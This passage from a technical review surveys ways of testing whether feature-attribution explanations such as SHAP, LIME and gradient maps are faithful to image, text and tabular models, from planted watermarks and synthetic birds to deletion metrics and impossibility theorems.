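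A grid test combines several images into one. Suppose a grid of four photographs shows a cat, a car, a tree and a boat, and the explainer is applied to the output "cat". The score is the share of attribution that falls in the cat's photograph, so a random map would get 0.25. Attribution anywhere in that photograph counts, so the explainer isn't penalised for highlighting the sofa under the cat if the network uses the sofa to recognise it. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the map found the right part of the photograph.

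Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that Focus!, a mosaic test of this kind, emphasizes where the attribution falls more than how large it is. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that a network trained only on single photographs may respond to a grid in unusual ways.

### Planted watermarks

Zhou and colleagues made a region essential by removing every other clue to the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and assigned the labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label. Some got a watermark, others blurred edges, a darkened center, or a stripe with shifted colors or random noise. A network that ignored the alteration could be right no more than half the time on average. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were over 95 percent accurate, which guessing would practically never achieve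 on 200 test photographs.

The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could label a photograph negative because the top has no watermark, and a map that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a region that covers all the possible places and measure the share of absolute attribution inside it. For an accurate network, they expect a share close to 1, whatever the size of the region.

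None of the five explainers tested reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 percent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average. That is 1.7 times the chance level, and the score after correcting for chance is 0.48. The explainers often did better when the watermark was present than when its absence decided the label.

The share should also have risen during training, as the networks came to depend on the alteration, but only SHAP's maps for watermarks showed a clear rise. Those maps also put more attribution in the region when the watermark was larger, which is a drawback for anyone trying to find artifacts too faint to notice.

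However, some attribution outside the region may be correct. Pixels that carry no information about the label by themselves can help a network interpret others, although Zhou and colleagues argue that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to high accuracy. For example, a network might compare the center of a photograph with its surroundings to tell whether the center is artificially dark, and a faithful map would then assign some attribution to the surroundings. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call such inputs suppressors and note that the best possible model has to use them. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison with the rest of the photograph, so low scores on watermarks are stronger evidence against an explainer than low scores on darkened centers.

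### Removing parts of a bird

Hesse and colleagues measure what the network responds to without changing the labels. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. Their program can redraw a bird without its beak, showing the background where the beak was instead of the blank patch that ordinary pixel removal leaves.

A network trained only on complete birds might respond erratically to one without a beak, so the researchers removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so its training label assigned equal probability to every species that had all the remaining parts.

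The importance of a part is the network's score for the correct species on the original image minus its score on the image without that part. An explanation's attribution for a part is the sum of its attributions over the pixels in that part. For each of 500 test images, Hesse and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the importances of the five parts and their attributions. They rescaled the average so that 0.5 means no correlation, and the table converts it back to the usual scale. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. RISE is an explainer that hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

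| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The best explainer differs by network, and on ResNet-50 none of them ranks the parts much better than chance. Retraining a network could change these correlations by up to about 0.06, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

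The explainers were much better at naming relevant parts than at ordering them. A part counts as named if it receives more than a certain share of the total attribution. As with decision rules, several sets of parts can each be sufficient to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues choose the sufficient set that best matches the explanation and compute the fraction of its parts that the explanation names. Integrated gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50. The measure is generous because the best-matching set may not be the one the network used, and an explanation that named all five parts would score 1.

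A second measure therefore penalizes an explanation for naming parts or background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5 percent. Integrated gradients scored 0.81 on this measure. The researchers chose the threshold for the named set to best balance the two kinds of measure.

Like other tests that remove one input at a time, this one can underestimate the importance of parts that duplicate each other's information. The wings come in six versions and the tail in nine, which makes 54 combinations for only 50 species, so a few parts are often enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the network handles each part separately, which may not be true.

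Region size matters here too, because adding up the attributions within each part favors large parts. A map that gave every pixel the same attribution would rank the parts by size. If the networks rely more on large parts, that map would have a positive correlation despite containing no information about the network. Testing a uniform map would show how much of the correlation is due to size.

The study also combines its measures into one overall score, which is misleading for LIME. LIME scored 0.91 for naming parts on VGG16 but only 0.3 overall, because the average includes two zeros for tests that the researchers did not run on it. They treated LIME's output as a division into important and unimportant pixels, although its coefficients could have provided a ranking.

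### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species that could be told apart by shape. To produce time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the center at up to 1,251 points. Removing a wing changes the part of the series that traces the wing. Their tabular data has three inputs with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. An input's importance is the drop in the model's output when the input falls by one step.

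They used a ResNet-50 for the silhouettes, a linear classifier on features from random filters for the time series, and a small neural network for the table. The models' F1 scores for predicting the labels were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98. The researchers compared explanations with the reference using the overlap score that keeps magnitudes. These are the results for six of the nine explainers, where KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that samples combinations of inputs:

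| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

Gradients get a near-perfect score on the table because of how importance is defined. Lowering an input by 0.01 reduces the output by almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient, so the reference is in effect a list of gradients. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP scored lower because they measured contributions relative to a baseline of zero, and SHAP scored lower in OpenXAI for the same reason. If the researchers had set each input to zero instead of lowering it by one step, the ranking might well have been different.

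On the silhouettes, gradients had a mean score of 0.378 with a standard deviation of 0.427. That is close to the largest possible spread for a score between 0 and 1, so most explanations must have scored near 0 or 1, and few near the mean.

LIME had the lowest overlap on the silhouettes but did best on a measure of how well the attributions separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.932, while gradients scored 0.500, which is the chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into patches of similar pixels, which separates the bird from the background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that both methods isolate the bird but fail to give its parts the right importance.

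The reference gives every pixel in a part the same importance, so a map that highlights only the tip of a wing gets a lower score even if the network uses only the tip.

KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series probably reflects how the researchers ran it more than SHAP in general. They treated each point of the series as a separate input and, to save computation, compared each series with only a small set of typical ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues caution that synthetic data may lack the complexity of real cases. They also argue that a model's low accuracy doesn't matter because the reference comes from the model's own responses. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the reference, but explainers may behave differently on a model that has learned its task well.

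### Maps that hardly depend on the model

An explainer that highlights whatever stands out in an image can score well against a region without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests for this. One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, and the other retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels. In both, the researcher compares the explainer's maps before and after the change.

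A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if the map still traces the dog, its overlap with the dog's outline is no evidence that the explainer detects what a trained network has learned. Adebayo and others found that some widely used explainers failed this test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong about both networks. Arras and colleagues therefore treat such tests as an auxiliary check.

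Clark and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in the third, no photographs did.

The first kind of network clearly learned to use the watermark. The probability that it gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat was 0.92 on similar data, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. For the second kind of network, this probability was 0.89 in both cases.

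The researchers then applied five explainers to the same test photographs with and without a watermark, and divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without, regardless of the network's training set. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio. When they compared the first two kinds of network, whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2 to 3 percent. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar results.

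A network can respond to a watermark even when the watermark is unrelated to the label, so Clark and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the attributions are largely independent of the model. The third kind of network was trained on photographs without watermarks, and its performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs had one. Some attribution to the watermark was therefore probably correct. Removing the watermark and recording how much each network's output changed would show how much attribution the watermark should have received.

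Their test with inverted colors is harder to dismiss. They stored the same photographs with 0 for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, then trained new networks on them, which performed about as well as the earlier ones. For two of the five explainers, the watermark now lowered the area's share of attribution instead of raising it, and for integrated gradients it did so on two of the three kinds of network. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline. A bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding but close to zero under the inverted one.

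## Can an explanation name the right inputs and still mislead, or name other inputs and be useful?

An explanation can name the inputs a model uses but disagree with its outputs, or agree with its outputs while naming other inputs. The table gives an example of each combination of input overlap and output agreement. Every input is true or false, and the inputs vary independently except where noted.

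| The model's output is true if | Explanation | Overlap | Output agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true | "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" | complete | 100% |
| exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true | "both x₁ and x₂" | complete | 25% |
| x₁ is true | "x₂", which always equals x₁ in the data | none | 100% |
| x₁ is true | "x₃", which is unrelated to x₁ | none | 50% |

If a model outputs true only when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, the explanation "both are true" names the right inputs but matches the model only when both are false. The explanation "x₁ and x₂ are equal" also names the right inputs, and it is wrong in every case.

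### The right inputs with the wrong relationship

Attributions don't show how inputs combine, so a reader can easily mistake "exactly one" for "both". Suppose a shop's model flags an order if exactly one of the billing address and the delivery address is abroad, and all four combinations are equally common. The model outputs 1 for an order with a foreign billing address and a domestic delivery address, compared with an average of 0.5. When SHAP restores the first address, the expected output stays at 0.5, and when it restores the second, the output rises to 1. The second address therefore gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over the two possible sequences gives each address an attribution of 0.25.

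These attributions name the only two inputs the model uses. The customer might reasonably conclude that both addresses count against her. If she then changed both, the model would flag her again, although changing either alone would have cleared the order. SHAP gives her the same two attributions for a different model that starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 for a foreign billing address and subtracts 0.5 for a foreign delivery address. With that model, changing both would have lowered her score from 1 to 0.

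The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose a model has a single input x and outputs x² − x. An explanation can only name x, so its overlap with the inputs the model uses is complete. At x = 1 the output is 0, and a slightly higher x would raise it. But if x is −0.8 in half of the comparison cases and 0.8 in the other half, the average output is 0.64, so SHAP gives x an attribution of −0.64. A reader who took the minus sign to mean that a higher x would lower the output would be wrong. A measure such as sign agreement won't detect this mistake if the reference set consists of contributions, because the reference has the same minus sign.

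In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) estimate how often the sign misleads for a family of models that includes this one. The output is axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They find that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time, for any method whose attributions sum to the output minus its baseline average, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. The stated conditions require only that xⁿ average between 0.5 and 1 over the baseline, which isn't quite enough. If every baseline value were 0.9 and n were 2, the signs would differ less than 1 percent of the time. The result does hold if x also averages zero over the baseline.

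Their main theorem covers models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. For any behavior near a given case and any attribution, there is a model that has both. One can construct it by leaving a model unchanged near the case and altering it further away, where some of the baseline cases lie. A SHAP attribution alone therefore cannot guarantee that raising an input will raise the output, or even that a small change in the input will have any effect.

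The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

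### The husky and the flute

For images, an explanation can name the right region and leave out almost everything else. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps of the pixels a network attends to. The maps are supposed to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", but they look nearly the same. If the dog is the reference set, both maps overlap heavily with it, and neither explains why the network would prefer one label to the other. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then don't learn that a wrong label would have had the same explanation. Rudin and Carlson add that such maps are often essentially the same for every label.

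However, similar maps can still be accurate. When a network chooses between only two labels, their probabilities sum to 1, so each pixel's gradient for one label is the negative of its gradient for the other. A correct map that shows only the size of the gradients is therefore identical for both labels. Showing the signs would distinguish the two maps, but it still wouldn't show whether the network responds to the fur, the ears or the outline.

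Sometimes people only need to know which part of an image the model used. Rudin and Carlson accept that a map can show that a network misclassified an object because it used a completely different part of the image. A developer who sees the snow behind a husky highlighted knows enough to collect photographs with other backgrounds.

### When a stand-in is useful

An explanation that names a stand-in for the input the model uses can be good enough for predicting the model's decisions on ordinary data. In the earlier example of a lender that approves applicants by income, a broker could predict every decision from home ownership, because the two matched exactly in the records. Home ownership may even be easier to check than income. The broker's predictions will be reliable as long as home ownership and income stay correlated in this way.

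When the question is about the world, naming inputs correlated with the ones the model uses can be more useful than naming the model's own inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukemia patients. The researchers trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others, on this data. They ranked the genes with two versions of SHAP. One credits only the inputs the model uses, while the other uses fitted replacements and so spreads credit over correlated inputs.

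The version that spread the credit found more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking. A gene that the model dropped may be the one that affects the response, so a list that included genes the model didn't use was a better guide to the biology. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defends spreading credit over genes that are active together, arguing that an analysis may legitimately credit several correlated inputs when each carries the same signal. Chen and colleagues also tried a different solution, an Elastic Net, which is a linear model that spreads its own weights over correlated inputs. An explanation of that model can credit several genes and still be faithful to it.

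### Advice, discrimination and repair

An explanation that names a stand-in for the input the model uses doesn't help someone who wants to know what to change. For example, the lender's model will still reject a tenant who buys a home but has the same income.

Chen and colleagues tested advice of this kind with a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP attribution and set them to their average values one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the version of SHAP that credits only the inputs the model uses. This was almost certain to happen, because setting an input to its average in a linear model removes exactly that input's contribution, and this version of SHAP ranks inputs by their contributions. The test shows that the gap is large, but it couldn't have favored the other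 version.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the loan example ignores the context in which people apply for credit. Applicants can seldom change one input without changing others. Someone who pays off a debt may have less in savings afterwards. That is a good reason to work out which inputs will change together before giving advice, but the applicant still needs to know which of those inputs the model uses.

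When people check a model for discrimination, an explanation that names a correlated input instead of the one the model uses can lead to a false accusation, as Rudin believes happened with COMPAS. It can also hide a real reliance on race by naming an input such as the postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that users can trust explanations that match a model's outputs but hide the inputs it uses.

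Chen and colleagues suggest that crediting inputs the model never received could be useful. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the explanation, the version of SHAP that uses fitted replacements gave it credit. They suggest SHAP could similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive input its developers excluded. But an auditor couldn't tell from the attribution whether a model used race itself or something correlated with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could also look for such substitutes by checking the correlations directly.

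Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that the sign of this borrowed credit is also unreliable. In the earlier example, the model used only x₁, but x₂ got a credit of 0.4 because its correlation with x₁ was 0.8. In a population where the correlation is −0.8, x₂ gets −0.4 for the same case and the same model. An auditor could conclude that an input helped applicants in one city and harmed them in another, although the model does not use it in either.

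To repair a model, developers need to know which input it uses and which others could replace it. Deleting an input the model doesn't use changes nothing, but if they delete the one it does use and retrain, the new model may use a substitute. An experiment by Mohseni and colleagues suggests how easily a model can switch inputs. They added exact copies of 20 inputs to the data for a malware detector made of boosted decision trees. The total attribution of the original inputs fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26, while accuracy stayed the same. They fault SHAP for crediting inputs the detector doesn't need, but they also report that the trees trained on the enlarged data used some of the copies, so SHAP was right to credit those copies when explaining those trees.

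Retraining can alter which of two correlated inputs a model relies on more, even without a deliberate change. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every pair of inputs in order). If one training run produces a model that relies more on income and another produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, no single ranking can be right about both models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

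Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated, and that their outcome can be a coin flip. This is too strong for an audit of one particular model. A ranking can be faithful and complete if it is allowed to change after retraining, and it should change if the retrained model relies on different inputs. The theorem does imply that an audit may be out of date as soon as the lender retrains. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more models and reporting ties between inputs that can't be separated. That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a rejected applicant needs to know about the model that rejected her.

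### Do the named inputs predict the output?

The measure that Rawal and colleagues propose in place of a reference set is called AXE, for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation". It rates an explanation by how well the inputs it ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. Take the n inputs with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Keep only those columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k cases whose values in those columns are closest to the case being explained.
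4. Predict the output for the case from the model's outputs for these neighbors.
5. Do this for every case, using each case's own explanation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

For example, suppose the data form four clusters, centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. For a case at (2, 2), if the explanation puts x₁ first, the neighbors come from the two clusters on the right, where every output is 1, so the prediction is correct. If it puts x₂ first, the neighbors come from the two upper clusters, where only half the outputs are 1, so the prediction is no better than chance.

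The search has to leave out the case itself, a step missing from the published algorithm. Otherwise, with k = 1, most cases would be their own nearest neighbors, and even a random explanation would score close to 1. Scores for a single case are also coarse. Rawal and colleagues compare four explanations of one diabetes prediction using five neighbors. SHAP scores 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4, so each method differs from the next by only one neighbor.

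The main test by Rawal and colleagues uses models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. On real data, each model's output depends only on a protected input, either race or gender. On the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, it depends on an irrelevant input instead, so the explainer names the irrelevant one. The researchers wrote explanations that each put one input first and scored them for ten such models, trained on credit and crime data. The true explanation always scored higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the manipulated ones (0.680 to 0.765). A measure that alters the named inputs and records the change in output failed to favor the true explanation for three of the ten models, and one that alters the remaining inputs failed for seven.

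This is a strong result against this deception, but the task suited AXE because a single input determined the output on real data, and the irrelevant inputs evidently predicted it much less well. AXE would also give a perfect score to an explanation of the shop's model that named both addresses, because neighbors with the same two addresses always have the same output. But AXE ignores signs, and it doesn't test whether the reader knows that the model looks for exactly one foreign address.

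Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, go further and claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. The claim is too broad because AXE cannot distinguish an input from an exact copy of it. Suppose a lender's data contain a column for gender and another for title, and the two match for every applicant. Whichever column an explanation names, AXE finds the same neighbors with the same outputs, so the score is the same for any k. A model that uses gender and a model that uses only the title would also get identical scores, because their outputs match for every applicant in the data.

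An imperfect copy is almost as hard to detect. If title and gender matched for 95 percent of applicants and the model used only gender, an explanation that named title instead would score about 0.95. The lowest score for a true explanation in the test was 0.955, so an auditor who didn't know the right answer would have no reason to reject the false one.

Rawal and colleagues deliberately adopt the principle that a model's behavior on cases outside the data should not affect the score, and the weakness follows from this principle. It protects AXE from models that behave differently on artificial cases. But when two columns always match, only cases outside the data can show which one the model uses. An auditor would have to change an applicant's title, leave her gender unchanged, and run the model again.

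## How does overlap compare with tests that alter the input?

An auditor can test an explanation without a reference set by changing one input and running the model again. Most measures of faithfulness work this way, altering the inputs an explanation names, or the ones it leaves out, and recording what happens to the output.

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of approving a loan. N is the named set, a is the list of attributions, and I is how much the test changes each input.

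| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without N) | high |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only N) | low |
| Prediction gap on important inputs | average size of s(x) − s(x′), with noise added to N | high |
| Prediction gap on unimportant inputs | the same, with noise added to all inputs outside N | low |
| Infidelity | average of (a·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | low |

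DeYoung and others introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for texts in the ERASER benchmark. Their sufficiency measures a loss of score, so a low value is good. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same name for a probability, which should be high. Agarwal and colleagues use the two prediction gaps in OpenXAI, which adds a little random noise to inputs instead of deleting them. Infidelity, which Yeh and others proposed in 2019, tests how well the attributions predict the fall in score after each change.

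The loan model used earlier to explain SHAP gives 0.9 with income and debt, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.2 with neither. An explanation that names income has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An explanation that names debt has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6. Naming income is therefore better on both measures.

Infidelity depends on which changes the test makes. SHAP's attributions were 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt, but removing income alone lowers the score by 0.6 and removing debt alone lowers it by 0.4. SHAP is off by 0.15 both times, so its infidelity is 0.15² = 0.0225, while attributions of 0.6 and 0.4 would have an infidelity of zero. Removing both inputs together lowers the score by 0.7, which is exactly what SHAP's attributions add up to, while the other attributions add up to 1.0. If the test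 removes both inputs a third of the time, SHAP has the lower infidelity, at 0.015 compared with 0.03.

The prediction gaps can also disagree with overlap. On the Adult Income data, plain gradients match the logistic regression's coefficients almost perfectly, and LIME matches them less well. But LIME has slightly better prediction gaps, 0.126 against 0.124 on the named inputs and 0.063 against 0.065 on the others. The data mix continuous and discrete inputs, and the noise may not affect both types equally. If so, the inputs with the largest coefficients may not be the ones that move the output most.

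### Unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with the named pixels blacked out may be unlike any image the model was trained on, which makes the model's output unreliable. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, report that a standard deletion measure sometimes scores completely random explanations above ones that match a reference set. This may be because random pixels are scattered over the whole image, so removing them makes it less like the training images than removing one compact object does.

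ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deletes the inputs an explanation names from the training data and trains a new model. The gaps then match what the new model saw in training, but that model may rely on different inputs from the original. Retraining also lets the new model learn from the gaps themselves. If an explainer outlines an object, the gap keeps the object's shape, and the new model can learn the label from that shape.

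*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAD, which fills the gaps left by deleted inputs with estimated values instead of retraining the model. The paper's own method regenerates the input and compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same number of items.

Zheng and colleagues do adjust the model, but without using any explanation. They fine-tune a copy of it on inputs with random parts missing, then never remove more during the test than they did during fine-tuning. If the limit is 10 percent and an explanation names 400 of an image's 1,000 patches, the test removes a random 100 of those 400. To check their measure, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer, so they knew how the versions should rank. Their measure recovered this ranking better than earlier ones on images, time series and texts. But the score describes the fine-tuned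 copy, which has learned to work without some of its inputs and may rely on different ones from the original.

Other researchers have abandoned deletion tests or corrected them. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) does not use deletion for concept-based explanations, partly because what remains after a deletion may not resemble anything the model normally processes. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that a test can remove different amounts of information for different explainers, depending on how their attributions are distributed, and corrects the score for the expected loss of information.

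An overlap score needs no altered cases if the reference set comes from a transparent model.

### Comparing explanations with random ones

Tests that alter the input can contradict one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four explanations of a one-sentence film review. Sufficiency ranks LIME last and a method that removes one word at a time first. Another measure, the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, swaps those two positions.

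To decide which measures to trust, they counted how often each one gives a better score to an explainer's attributions than to random attributions. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of two models and three collections of texts. These are the average percentages:

| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
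| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation of attributions with the effect of removing each word | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the attributions and the model's score as words are added back, from least to most important. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which each need at most five runs of the model, while the two correlation measures need one run per word.

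The percentages in the bottom row are low because most pairs are ties, which count against the measure, not because random attributions usually win. Deleting the top word either changes the label or doesn't, so ties are common. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, found that deleting the top word of a random explanation changed the label for 3.4 percent of sentences from film reviews. If that figure also holds for BERT on the same collection, the random explanation won in at most 3.4 percent of pairs. The explainer won in 14.8 percent, so the measure would be right in at least 81 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. Comprehensiveness was right in 75 percent on that collection.

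Zhou and Shah also tried a measure similar to monotonicity that uses only ranks. Random explanations scored highest, at 0.599, while LIME scored 0.342. This is probably because a good ranking leaves the model's score almost unchanged until the last few words are restored, and the order of the tiny changes before then is mostly noise.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows whether the explainer's attributions were better than the random ones in each pair. Two of the six explainers averaged the numbers in a word's gradient or integrated gradient, and Bastings and colleagues found that averaging made gradients much worse at finding planted words. A measure that scored such an explanation below a random one may therefore sometimes have been right. Chan and colleagues suggest using transparent models in future, which would supply a reference set.

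### An explainer that optimizes the score

Anyone who can run the model can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so an explainer can search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah built one that does. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. It scores rankings by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of named words.

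They then checked the explainer on models with planted inputs. They gave film-review sentences random labels and made the text reveal the label by adding a word, adding a sentence or swapping common words (for example, using "a" for one label and "the" for the other). They tested each change in two versions, one that altered texts of both labels and one that altered texts of only one label. The right-hand column averages the precision over these six tests.

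| Explainer | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Average precision on planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized search | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Size of gradient | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.20 |

The search clearly beats LIME on the score it optimizes but does not beat it on the planted words. Gradient size is far behind integrated gradients on the deletion score but slightly ahead on the planted words. Still, optimizing the score did not make the explanations worse than LIME's, and Zhou and Shah recommend their explainer for practical use.

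The search had its largest advantage over the other explainers when the researchers added a sentence only to texts with one of the labels. Its precision there was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for LIME. Deleting the added sentence makes the text look like the other class, so the deletion score identifies that sentence. Deleting a swapped "a", however, leaves a text with neither "a" nor "the", and precision on the two word-swapping tests was only 0.60 and 0.54. The reference set may partly explain those low figures. The swaps changed 27 percent of the words, or about five in an average sentence, and a model may need only one or two of them to predict the label.

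An explainer cannot optimize its precision on planted words in the same way, because it has no information about which words the researchers planted. Overlap with a transparent model lacks this protection, because a gradient method can recover the coefficients of a logistic regression directly. That is how plain gradients reached near-perfect scores in OpenXAI.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It optimizes scores based on removing and restoring pixels. It then evaluates the results with two methods of altering the image, because the choice of method can affect the scores.

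### Later tests of the measures

If a transparent model is its own explanation, a good measure should give that explanation a perfect score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures this way, including infidelity, in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images and used the pixels on each image's path through the tree as the explanation. Even the best measure was 30 percent away from a perfect score. The researchers conclude that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

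The conclusion goes too far, because the explanations may not have been perfect. A path can include inputs that don't affect the output for that image. The explanations also weighted each pixel by the impurity criterion, which reflects how well a split sorts the training images. Infidelity measures whether the attributions predict changes in the output for one image, and there is no reason to expect impurity weights to do that. Some of the 30 percent could therefore reflect a real mismatch between the attributions and the model's behavior. Unfamiliar inputs are a less likely cause, at least for the image set with a black background, where blacking out pixels changes little.

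Zaman and Srivastava's test, on which CC-SHAP often did little better than guessing, is a harder version of the comparison by Chan and colleagues. It replaces the random explanation with one that would be faithful to a differently edited copy of the model.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran LIME, SHAP and single-input removal on 32 datasets. They found that the scores seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its inputs. An explainer's score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

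### One list, several claims

Measures can disagree even if none of them is faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation does not by itself specify what it means. A list of two inputs could mean that the output depends on them, which is what comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support the output, which is what sufficiency tests. Attributions could also be meant to predict how the score will change, which is what infidelity tests.

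They prove that these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four inputs, A to D, and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1.

| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
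| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The rankings can differ because the inputs interact. Removing A or B has the largest effect when inputs are removed one at a time, but keeping just those two gives a score of only 1.

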